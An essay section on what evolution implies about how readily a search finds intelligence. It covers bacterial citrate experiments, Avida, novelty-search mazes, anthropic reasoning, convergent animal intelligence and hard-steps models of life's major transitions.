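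In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, the researchers added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, then left the bacteria for a week before moving them to fresh medium. A cell that could take up even a little citrate had days to benefit from it while its neighbours starved. The researchers obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, most within three to eleven weeks.

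Some of these flasks had the same concentration of citrate as Lenski's broth. Over nine weeks, the trait evolved in 15 of 16 flasks of a common laboratory strain called K-12, in 4 of 12 flasks of strain B, and in 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's ancestral strain, which had yielded no citrate-eating mutants among 8.4 trillion cells in Blount's tests.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues attribute the difference to the daily transfers. In their model, the process begins when a cell acquires extra copies of the citrate gene, which let in a little citrate but also somewhat harm the cell. In Lenski's experiment, the extra copies help only between the time the glucose runs out and the next transfer, when the cell must compete for glucose again. In a flask left for a week, the same cell multiplies, and its descendants have time to acquire the promoter they still need to use citrate fully.

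The starting strain also mattered. The ancestral strain in Lenski's experiment has a small deletion that keeps the second gene, which recovers the lost nutrient, switched off. K-12 has no such defect and needs only an extra copy of that gene, a common kind of mutation. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tried strains that lacked the citrate gene, and none of them evolved the trait. The search was short because the genome already contained a working transporter and the bacteria only had to switch it on.

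The speed-up is very large, but the published comparison of 12 to 100 generations with more than 30,000 overstates it, because starving bacteria go through few generations however long they stay in the flask. Measured in calendar time, the speed-up is from 15 years to a few weeks, a factor of roughly 70 to 290.

Researchers agree that the trait evolves quickly under starvation, but they disagree about what the speed means. Leon and colleagues attribute it to the fact that when cells without the mutation can hardly reproduce, the mutation is an advantage whatever other mutations the cell carries. Van Hofwegen and colleagues call the trait's rarity in Lenski's experiment "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They are right that 31,500 generations doesn't measure how difficult the genetic changes are. But "artifact" wrongly suggests that Lenski's procedure concealed a true rate of evolution,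 when the rate depends on the conditions. The trait is common with weekly transfers and depends much less on history than it does with daily transfers, where it is rare and competes with many mutations that improve growth on glucose.

They also conclude that *E. coli* is less able to evolve than biologists assume, but their experiment doesn't show this. They reason that every change they found altered the control of an existing gene and none created a gene with a new function. The experiment selected for citrate use, which an existing gene could supply, so it didn't test whether the bacteria could evolve a new one.

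### Programs that reproduce

Experiments on evolving computer programs can separate the value of a final trait from the value of the steps that lead to it, which is hard to do with bacteria. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software world of short programs that copy themselves. Each program is a string of instructions chosen from 26 kinds. Copying sometimes changes, adds or deletes an instruction. Programs compete for computing time, and each new program replaces an existing one, so those that copy themselves faster become more common.

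A program could also gain computing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation in the instruction set is "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nand operations in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions. Performing a function multiplied a program's speed, by 2 for the simplest functions and by 32 for EQU. Selection was therefore much stronger than in the citrate experiment, where the first step gave an advantage of 2.4% at best.

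Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but perform none of the functions, then evolved for about 16,000 generations. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations where all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of the 50 where only EQU earned a reward.

The second group of populations failed despite testing more genomes on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They tested more because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. Both figures are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the starting length. Without rewards for simpler functions, the programs were searching a flat landscape, where extra trials help little, as the theory of search times predicts.

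The shorter programs complicate the comparison slightly. In the successful populations, genomes had usually grown longer before EQU appeared, which gave them more room for new instructions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the lack of room, not only from the lack of rewarded steps. Fifty failures are also compatible with a true success probability of up to about 6%. Neither point comes close to explaining the difference between none and 23.

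Lenski and colleagues also tested whether EQU depended on any particular simpler function. They removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, and ran ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), and at least once under each of the 36 conditions. So although the populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, no particular one was essential.

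Critics could object that the researchers rigged the experiment by choosing a function that can be built from simpler useful ones. Lenski and colleagues reply that this is "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". That is a sound defence of the theory, but it limits what anyone can infer about other traits. The researchers knew which simpler functions could be combined to make EQU, and they gave larger rewards for harder functions. Their result shows what happens when a series of rewarded steps leads to a trait, but not whether such a series leads to intelligence or to any given ability of an AI system.

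### Harmful steps on successful paths

Because the software recorded every program, Lenski and colleagues could follow a successful line of descent one mutation at a time. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful mutations did little damage and may simply have spread along with useful ones. But the mutation at step 110 destroyed one of the simplest logic functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it, and the next mutation in one of them produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that program, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on the mutation.

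In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it arose, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed those three paths, though it might have found others. The populations could take these paths because a weakened program isn't eliminated immediately and occasionally has an offspring with the right further mutation before it dies out.

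In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. Yet in the closely studied case, the function needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which were also used for simpler functions. A researcher who tested the parent would have found that it could not perform EQU, although it already had nearly everything the function required. The final step also usually broke something else, and in 20 of the 23 populations it would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

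### Mazes with misleading rewards

In Avida, extra rewards made a difficult function reachable. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed in *Abandoning Objectives* that a reward can also lead a search away from its target. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The method started with very simple networks and gradually added connections.

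One version of the search scored each network in the obvious way, by how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. But a maze has dead ends near the goal. A robot in one of them scores well, and has to move further from the goal before it can do better.

The second version ignored the goal and rewarded novelty. It compared the robot's final position with those of other robots in the current population and with an archive of unusual earlier ones. The score was the average distance to the nearest of these positions:

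novelty = (sum of the distances to the k nearest final positions) / k

A robot that stopped where many others had stopped scored badly, however close it was to the goal. A third version assigned scores at random, to test whether either reward helped at all. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

| Score used for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
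| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than rewarding nothing. On the medium maze it always succeeded eventually, but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for rewarding novelty. A later comparison, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), used an even more misleading maze, and rewarding progress found no solution in 100 runs.

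Lehman and Stanley present novelty search as evidence that the best way to pursue an ambitious goal is sometimes to ignore it. But the method depends on a well-chosen definition of what counts as different, so it is less untargeted than it may look. They defined a robot's behaviour as its final position in a maze. Because the maze is enclosed, it has a limited number of final positions, and a search that keeps looking for new ones will eventually reach the goal.

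Two of their variations support this reading. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could earn novelty endlessly by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. When they kept the walls but defined behaviour as distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated positions equally far from the goal as the same even if they lay in different parts of the maze. Novelty search worked well only when the set of possible behaviours was limited and the measure of behaviour distinguished those that led further through the maze.

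### From rare to routine

The largest changes in each experiment, side by side, are these:

| Trait | Conditions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on citrate | Lenski's ancestor, daily transfers, over 60,000 generations | 1 of 12 |
| | The same ancestor, weekly transfers, nine weeks | 6 of 12 |
| | Strain K-12, weekly transfers, nine weeks | 15 of 16 |
| EQU | Only EQU rewarded | 0 of 50 |
| | All nine functions rewarded | 23 of 50 |
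| Solving the hard maze | Closeness rewarded | 3 of 40 |
| | Novelty rewarded | 39 of 40 |

In the Avida and maze experiments, the researchers changed only the reward. The possible designs and the share of them that could do the task stayed the same, so the trait's abundance can't explain any of the difference in results. Changing the reward raised the share of runs that solved the maze from 7.5% to 97.5%, and the share that evolved EQU from zero to nearly half. For citrate, the starting strain also made a difference.

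This is a problem for the inference from "training keeps what works" to "training will find powerful capabilities". Every search in the table that selected on a score kept what worked by that score, yet some of these searches nearly always failed. In the successful ones, the rewards favoured useful intermediate steps, and in these experiments the conditions were chosen by people who already knew what they wanted. Van Hofwegen and colleagues lengthened the interval between transfers because they wanted citrate users, and the Avida researchers rewarded the components of EQU.

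People also can't always tell in advance which rewards will do this. Closeness to the goal was a sensible measure, and the search that rewarded it solved the medium maze in all 40 runs, but it solved the next maze in only 3 out of 40. Someone who had tested it only on the medium maze would have had little reason to expect that drop.

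## Human intelligence: what one success shows when we are its product

Lenski's laboratory could report that one population in twelve had evolved citrate use because it could also count the eleven that had not. Nobody can make such a count for human intelligence, because Earth is the only planet where anyone has observed life. Nobody knows how many other planets have had life without evolving a species that could study it.

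The one known case is also a biased sample. Suppose only citrate-eating bacteria could do science. Scientists in a flask where citrate use had evolved would see one success in the only flask they had examined. They would see the same thing if theirs were the only success among twelve million flasks. This is a selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes produce observers.

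People are in the same position as those bacteria. In both the easy and the hard scenario that Shulman and Bostrom compare, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, even if this happens on only one living planet in 10^1000. The observation has a probability of 1 in both scenarios, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Philosophers have not settled how people should reason from the fact that they exist. It is therefore unclear whether we should think intelligence is common on the grounds that our existence would be an astonishing coincidence if intelligence were that rare.

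### The coin toss

Shulman and Bostrom consider two principles. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of their reference class, a group of observers such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

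The two give different answers in a simple example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a room, and the rooms are numbered consecutively from 1. One of these people, who knows all this, sees that their room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, the answer before looking is one half, because simply being in a room is what everyone would experience after either result. The number then counts as evidence. After heads everyone has a number up to 10, but after tails only one person in a hundred does, so

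P(heads | low number) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99%.

Under SIA, the person multiplies the probability of each result by the number of people who would be in the same situation. Before looking at the door, that number is ten for heads and a thousand for tails, so tails is a hundred times as likely. After seeing a low number, it is ten for both, because ten rooms have low numbers in either case, so the probability of each result returns to one half.

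| | Probability of heads before looking | Probability of heads after finding a low number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Both rows have uncomfortable implications. With SIA, someone who has seen only the inside of a room is 99% sure that a fair coin landed tails. With SSA alone, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have already found a low number, everyone in it has a low number however the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at one half instead of rising to 100/101. Adding SIA removes this dependence. Widening the class makes any one observation less typical, but the extra weight SIA gives to having more observers exactly offsets this.

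### Common or rare intelligence under each assumption

A universe where intelligence is extremely hard to evolve resembles heads, since it contains few observers. Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, the number of observers makes no difference, because every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet. Someone who began by giving the two scenarios equal probability should still do so after learning that humans evolved.

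Under SIA, the same person should now consider the easy scenario 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it would contain about that many times more planets with observers like us. Almost no evidence could reverse this. If biologists found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the overall odds would still favour the easy one by 10^976 to 1.

However, SIA counts observers who see what we see, and we see no sign of aliens, so it doesn't simply favour making intelligence as common as possible. If civilisations were common and able to spread, an older one might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. SIA therefore favours explanations of why we see no aliens that still allow many planets like ours, such as that travel between stars is impossible or that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. According to Shulman and Bostrom, even someone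 who initially gave such explanations a probability of 0.1% would come to prefer them to the explanation that intelligence is rare. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as in the hard scenario.

The main objection to SIA is that it lets us answer an empirical question almost a priori. How hard it is to evolve a mind ought to depend on facts about genes, neurons and environments, yet a person who knew none of these facts could use SIA to reach the same near-certainty. SIA also implies that anyone who gives a nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it is real. It can turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into extreme confidence, because simulated observers could vastly outnumber all others.

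One reader replied online to Shulman and Bostrom that the example with infinitely many observers shows the danger of using infinity carelessly, not a flaw in SIA. That may be right, but the problem remains for intelligence, because the factor of 10^1000 is finite and still overwhelms any evidence biologists could realistically collect. Defenders of SIA can accept this consequence and rely on the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Anyone who doesn't accept SIA needs evidence for that premise that the selection effect hasn't distorted.

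### Why echolocation counts

Such evidence comes from traits that our ancestors didn't need. Every evolved observer will find that the steps leading to its own intelligence happened, however improbable they were, but it won't necessarily find that its planet also has bats.

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose someone gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that echolocation evolves on all planets with observers like us and that it evolves on only 1% of them. Earth has echolocating animals, which was certain under the first hypothesis and had a 1% probability under the second, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of the first. The calculation is the same as for the low room number under SSA.

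This reasoning works only if we would also have treated the absence of echolocation as evidence that it doesn't evolve easily. If we considered only traits that exist, every trait would look easy to evolve. The reasoning also tells us only how easily echolocation evolves on a planet that already has whatever intelligent observers require. Bats have nervous systems, and if human intelligence requires one too, we can't learn from bats how hard it was for the first nervous system to evolve.

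The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside the human line. Suppose a crow's mental abilities were so hard to evolve that only one in a million planets with life produced them. The selection effect would explain why our ancestors reached that level, but it would give no reason to expect crows to reach it too.

### Octopuses, corvids and elephants

Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. To identify a case, they need to know whether the two species' last common ancestor had the trait, because if it did, both may have inherited it.

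The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal from which earthworms also descend. Moravec had stressed how primitive its nervous system was. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. They use tools, remember, and communicate by sight. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) mentions octopuses that escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields.

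Corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, are much closer relatives of ours. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food from a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools for catching insects and deceive other birds to protect their stores of food. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023), in *Why birds are smart*, judge that corvids and parrots have abilities comparable to those of chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400.

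Elephants are even closer to us. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review which argues that they are comparable to the non-human great apes because elephants use tools, have a sense of number, show empathy and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans, as dated in 2012 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | 569 to 582 million, or around 635 million |
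| Corvids | about 300 million years ago | about 319 million from DNA, about 355 million or more from footprints |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | about 80 million |

Researchers have since revised all three dates. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates the origin of Bilateria, the group of animals that includes octopuses and humans, to between 569 and 582 million years ago. *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* puts it nearer the start of the Ediacaran period, which began about 635 million years ago.

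The median of 30 recent estimates from DNA was that the lines leading to birds and mammals separated 319 million years ago. Then Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, described clawed footprints on a slab of Australian sandstone between 354 and 359 million years old. They think an early relative of reptiles made them. If so, the line leading to reptiles and birds had already separated from the line leading to mammals when the footprints were made, or was just doing so.

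Elephants belong to a group of mammals that began in Africa and split from our branch at or near the first division among placental mammals. *On the origin of animals and placental mammals* (Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dates the common ancestor of placentals to about 80 million years ago and rejects the view that it lived after the extinction of the large dinosaurs.

None of these revisions affects the argument much. An earlier split gives the two lines more time to evolve separately, but the argument depends more on how much of a brain their common ancestor already had. The octopus is therefore the strongest of the three cases, and elephants are the weakest because their common ancestor with us already had a mammal's brain.

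### Bird brains and mammal brains

It was long unclear how much of the brain circuitry for complex thinking was already present in the common ancestor of corvids and mammals. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, an outer sheet of the brain with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead of this sheet, and one cluster, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contains circuits much like those of the neocortex.

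In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded from this likeness that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from their common ancestor. A few decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different areas, which suggested that their circuits had evolved separately. If Karten was right, a crow's intelligence might depend on the same lucky evolutionary step as ours, whereas separate origins would mean that evolution produced a suitable circuit at least twice.

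Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this dispute. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit with three stations, in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The researchers injected embryos with a substance that newly forming cells take up, which showed when the neurons at each station had formed.

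Neurons form in a different order in the chick and the mouse. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive signals form first, but in the mouse's cortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse's cortex join the circuit's combining station, while the last to form in the chick's ridge stay outside the circuit. The team also recorded which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, were very similar in the two species. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged so far that no group of early chick neurons had the combination of active genes typical of a mouse cortical cell type.

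Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and came to work alike. Their argument assumes that circuits inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way. They acknowledge that some researchers treat cells with matching gene activity as inherited even when they develop differently. Biologists also disagree about how many basic regions this part of the brain has and how they correspond across species, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains.

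The other two studies both support and qualify the conclusion. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues likewise found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many excitatory types have diverged. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. They found that some excitatory neurons in birds have control sequences resembling those of deep-layer neurons in the mammalian cortex, so the circuits of birds and mammals probably evolved using some of the same inherited genetic tools.

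Experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine disagreed about whose view the results supported. Maria Tosches of Columbia University said that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. For the argument from evolution, the new studies suggest that evolution can repeatedly assemble the circuit if it starts with the right parts. Those parts may have come from the common ancestor, and the studies don't show how hard they were to evolve.

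### What the animals cannot rule out

The same problem affects the octopus, though less severely. Its last common ancestor with us had neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom take nervous systems to have evolved only once. Neurons may therefore have been arbitrarily hard to evolve, in which case the intelligence of every clever animal on Earth depends on one piece of luck. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious trait that made intelligence easier to evolve. The eyes of different animal lineages all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had. All animal intelligence might similarly depend on an equally old and obscure mechanism.

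Separate lineages can also benefit from the same lucky conditions. Earth's geology or position in the Solar System might be unusually favourable, or a single event could have helped several lineages at once. If large-brained mammals and birds could evolve only because an asteroid had removed the large dinosaurs, the intelligence of elephants and crows would be less independent of ours than their separate ancestry suggests.

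Another limit is that an octopus's brain might work in a way that suits an octopus but can't develop much further. Similarly, a chess program can beat any human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general thinker by making it larger. The evidence from birds is somewhat more reassuring. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that the bird brain is the only existing alternative to the primate design that has reached a similar number of neurons. But it adds that few people have tried to compare the intelligence of birds and primates in any detail.

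The fact that only humans have reached human-level intelligence is weak evidence that the last stretch is hard, because of a further selection effect. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are firmly established as the dominant tool-using animal. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from following, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet, even where intelligence evolves easily. Without a second case, there is no convergent example for the stretch from crow to human, so the main evidence about that stretch is the dates at which the various transitions happened.

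Some made-up numbers illustrate how much octopuses and crows should change someone's mind under SSA. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, and divides the other 50% equally among five possible bottlenecks: the origin of life, complex cells, neurons, the step from simple nervous systems to crow-like minds, and the step from crow-like minds to human ones. If octopuses and crows rule out the fourth bottleneck and fit all the other hypotheses equally well, the probability that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve rises from 50% to 50/90, or about 56%.

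Engineers who already have computers may care only about the last three bottlenecks, since they don't need to create life or cells. In this example, the probability that one of those three was extremely hard falls from 30% to about 22%. The evidence from animals is therefore modest, and its strength depends on how likely the fourth bottleneck seemed beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom similarly think the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but is still consistent with it having been extremely hard.

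### When a bigger brain is worth its cost

The argument from evolution assumes that evolution could reach intelligence and that selection favours steps towards it. The second assumption is doubtful for most animals.

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, compared the number of neurons in the brains of 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles. Birds and mammals have about twenty times as many neurons as reptiles of the same weight. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, while a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has 164 million. Yet the researchers found only four major jumps in the number of neurons for a given body size in more than 300 million years of evolution. These came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a group of land birds that includes owls, parrots and songbirds. The ancestors of crows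 and the ancestors of humans each went through two of these jumps.

The researchers found no major jump within the other reptiles, despite their long history. They think the reason is energy. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons and stays high even at rest. Reptiles survive by using very little energy, so they can't support many neurons. Birds and mammals already use a lot of energy to keep warm, so extra neurons add a smaller percentage to the total, and a cleverer animal may make up for the extra use by finding more food. On this account, intelligence became worth having in birds and mammals because of a change in metabolism that had nothing to do with thinking.

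Experiments with guppies help to separate a lack of reward from a lack of suitable mutations. Researchers bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After only two generations, the relative brain size of the two groups differed by 9%, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that the large-brained females did better at a learning task, but the biologists Healy and Rowe dispute that this shows a general link between brain size and learning.

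Guppies evidently carry enough genetic variation to evolve larger brains quickly. If they haven't done so in the wild, the most likely reason is that larger brains usually aren't an overall advantage. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* notes that the energy a brain uses can cancel its benefits or even make a smaller brain better. However, a 9% difference in brain size is far from a new kind of mind, and mutations for larger changes may be much rarer.

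According to the expensive brain hypothesis, a larger brain also leaves an animal less energy for growth and reproduction, so the animal matures slowly, has fewer young, and needs a long life to compensate. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* reports that relative brain size accounts for about 4% of the variation in lifespan among birds, compared with 13% among mammals and over 40% among primates.

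A harsh and changeable environment doesn't by itself push a species towards intelligence, even though clever animals can adapt their behaviour to it. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* finds two successful ways of coping with such environments among 272 species of birds that stay in one region all year. Some have large brains and raise few young, while others have small brains and breed so fast that their numbers recover after a bad season.

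Even where brains grow, better reasoning may not be the cause. Van Schaik and Song (2023) observe that brains have tended to enlarge over evolutionary time, but that brain size also rises with the amount of sensory information an animal handles and the precision of its movements. Sharper senses and finer control might explain some of the growth, although comparisons between species also link larger brains to greater cognitive ability.

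This makes it harder to defend the general claim that a search which keeps useful changes will usually find intelligence. Natural selection also kept useful changes in crocodiles, guppies and fast-breeding birds, but most of those changes were not gains in intelligence. A deliberate search could still do better. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in contests between parasites and immune systems, and that engineers could reward intelligence directly, which might greatly reduce the computation they need. They would still need a score that rewards the intermediate steps, and the maze experiments showed that a sensible-looking score can fail to do that.

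## The timing of life's major transitions

We can't tell from octopuses and crows how hard it was for evolution to produce the first neurons, or to get from a crow-like mind to a human one. Some researchers have tried to find out from the dates of life's major transitions. If a transition usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few planets where it happens should have a distinctive history, and researchers can check whether Earth's history matches.

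The physicist Brandon Carter began this work in 1983 by noting that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime, although the pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the rate at which a star burns its fuel. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) recount in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Carter considered how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it needed much less than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it needed about the same time, the match would be an unexplained accident. If it needed much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before observers evolved, and on the few where they did evolve, the process would probably have used up much of the time available. Carter preferred this last explanation and concluded that observers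 like us are rare.

### How many hard steps

Carter supposed that intelligence required a number of hard steps, n, each with an expected wait much longer than the period T for which the planet is habitable. If a hard step has a small chance λ of happening in any billion years, its chance of happening within t billion years is about λt. The chance that n such steps all happen by time t, in the right order, is about

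λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × t^n / n!

This is tiny on any given planet. But among the planets where all the steps happen by time T, the share that had already finished by time t is

(t / T)^n

With one hard step, half of the successful planets finish in the first half of the habitable period. With four, only one in sixteen does. The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Dividing the first by the second gives a simple estimate:

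n = time taken / time left

Carter assumed that life on Earth could last as long as the Sun, about another five billion years, and so proposed only one or two hard steps. Later models predicted much less time for complex life. As the Sun brightens, chemical reactions between rain and rock should remove more carbon dioxide from the air, and most models predicted that land plants would run out of it in about a billion years.

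Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used recent data suggesting that these reactions speed up less with warming than modellers had assumed. In most of their simulations of this kind, plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat kills them. Their model averages conditions over the whole planet, and they can't rule out the earlier death by starvation. If the habitable period began with the first liquid water, 4.4 billion years ago, the estimates are:

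| Habitable time left | Total habitable period, T | Implied number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 5.4 billion years | 4.4 / 1 = 4.4 |
| 1.86 billion years | 6.26 billion years | 4.4 / 1.86 = 2.4 |

Both estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single finishing date. Even with a billion years left, a planet with one hard step would have a 19% chance of finishing as late as Earth did, and a planet with twelve would have a 9% chance of finishing as early. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) likewise calls our late arrival "weak evidence" that life develops into intelligence at a low rate.

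The dates of earlier steps provide a further check, because on successful planets the hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, at intervals of T/(n + 1). Mills and colleagues compiled the most popular candidates from the literature: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion that the formula gives for five steps and a billion years left.

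This agreement is less impressive than it looks. In Carter's model, the dates of the hard steps are distributed like n points dropped at random on a timeline, so the standard deviation of the gaps on any one planet should be nearly as large as their average length. The actual gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, which makes them more regular than the model would usually produce. Researchers also already knew the dates of the candidate steps when they chose them.

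### Why the dates don't show how hard a step was

The rates λ cancel out of the formula for the finishing time. Suppose there are three hard steps. If the expected wait for each is ten times the habitable period, about one planet in 6,000 completes them all. If it is a million times the habitable period, about one in 6 × 10^18 does. The successful planets have practically the same distribution of dates in both cases, because they all had to fit every step into the same period. As Graham and colleagues point out, intelligent life could be extremely rare even if there was only one hard step.

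Dates can still rule out fast steps. Suppose a single step had to happen within 5.2 billion years and took 4.2 billion. That date is about 430 times as probable if the expected wait was a trillion years as it is if the wait was half a billion. But raising the expected wait from a trillion years to a billion billion changes the date's probability by less than 0.2%.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) included this asymmetry in a fuller calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They chose a list of transitions and estimated the expected wait for each, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and estimating their number. They assumed that each transition's chance of occurring per year stayed constant over time. The expected waits could range from about the division time of a bacterium to 10^10 billion years, and each factor of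 ten in that range had the same initial probability. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions, correcting for the selection effect.

The table shows the model's probability that intelligence is reasonably likely on a planet like Earth, before and after accounting for the dates. It uses three thresholds because "reasonably likely" can mean several things.

| Transitions included | Chance of success above 1% | Above 1 in 10^12 | Above 1 in 10^24 |
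|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

With three transitions, the probability that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving falls from 27% to about 0.22% once the dates are taken into account. There is a 70% probability that the chance was below 1 in 10^24. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare 10^24 with the number of stars in the observable universe.

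The claim that intelligence is extraordinarily rare depends heavily on the longest wait the model allows. The dates make fast transitions unlikely, but the initial assumptions determine how the remaining probability is divided between slow transitions and extremely slow ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how low the limit must be to change the conclusion. In the three-transition model, a limit of about 40 billion years gives a 10% probability that intelligence had more than a one-in-ten chance of evolving. Lowering the limit to about 6 billion years raises that probability to 50%.

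They consider such limits unreasonably strict, because a transition might require a rare combination of many elements that does nothing until it is complete. Finding that combination could take an enormously long time, like opening a combination lock without knowing when some of the digits are right, but whether the real transitions were like this is in dispute. The choice of transitions also matters. Including four instead of two lowers the probability in the first column from 42% to 18% before the model uses any dates.

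The argument from evolution to AI also depends on which transitions were rare. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left out intelligence and included only the origin of life and of eukaryotes, the probability that both had more than a 1% chance of happening in time was still only 4.1%. Most of the rarity could therefore come from chemistry and cell biology that engineers don't have to repeat. Intelligent life could be very rare in the universe even if animals with brains evolved intelligence fairly easily.

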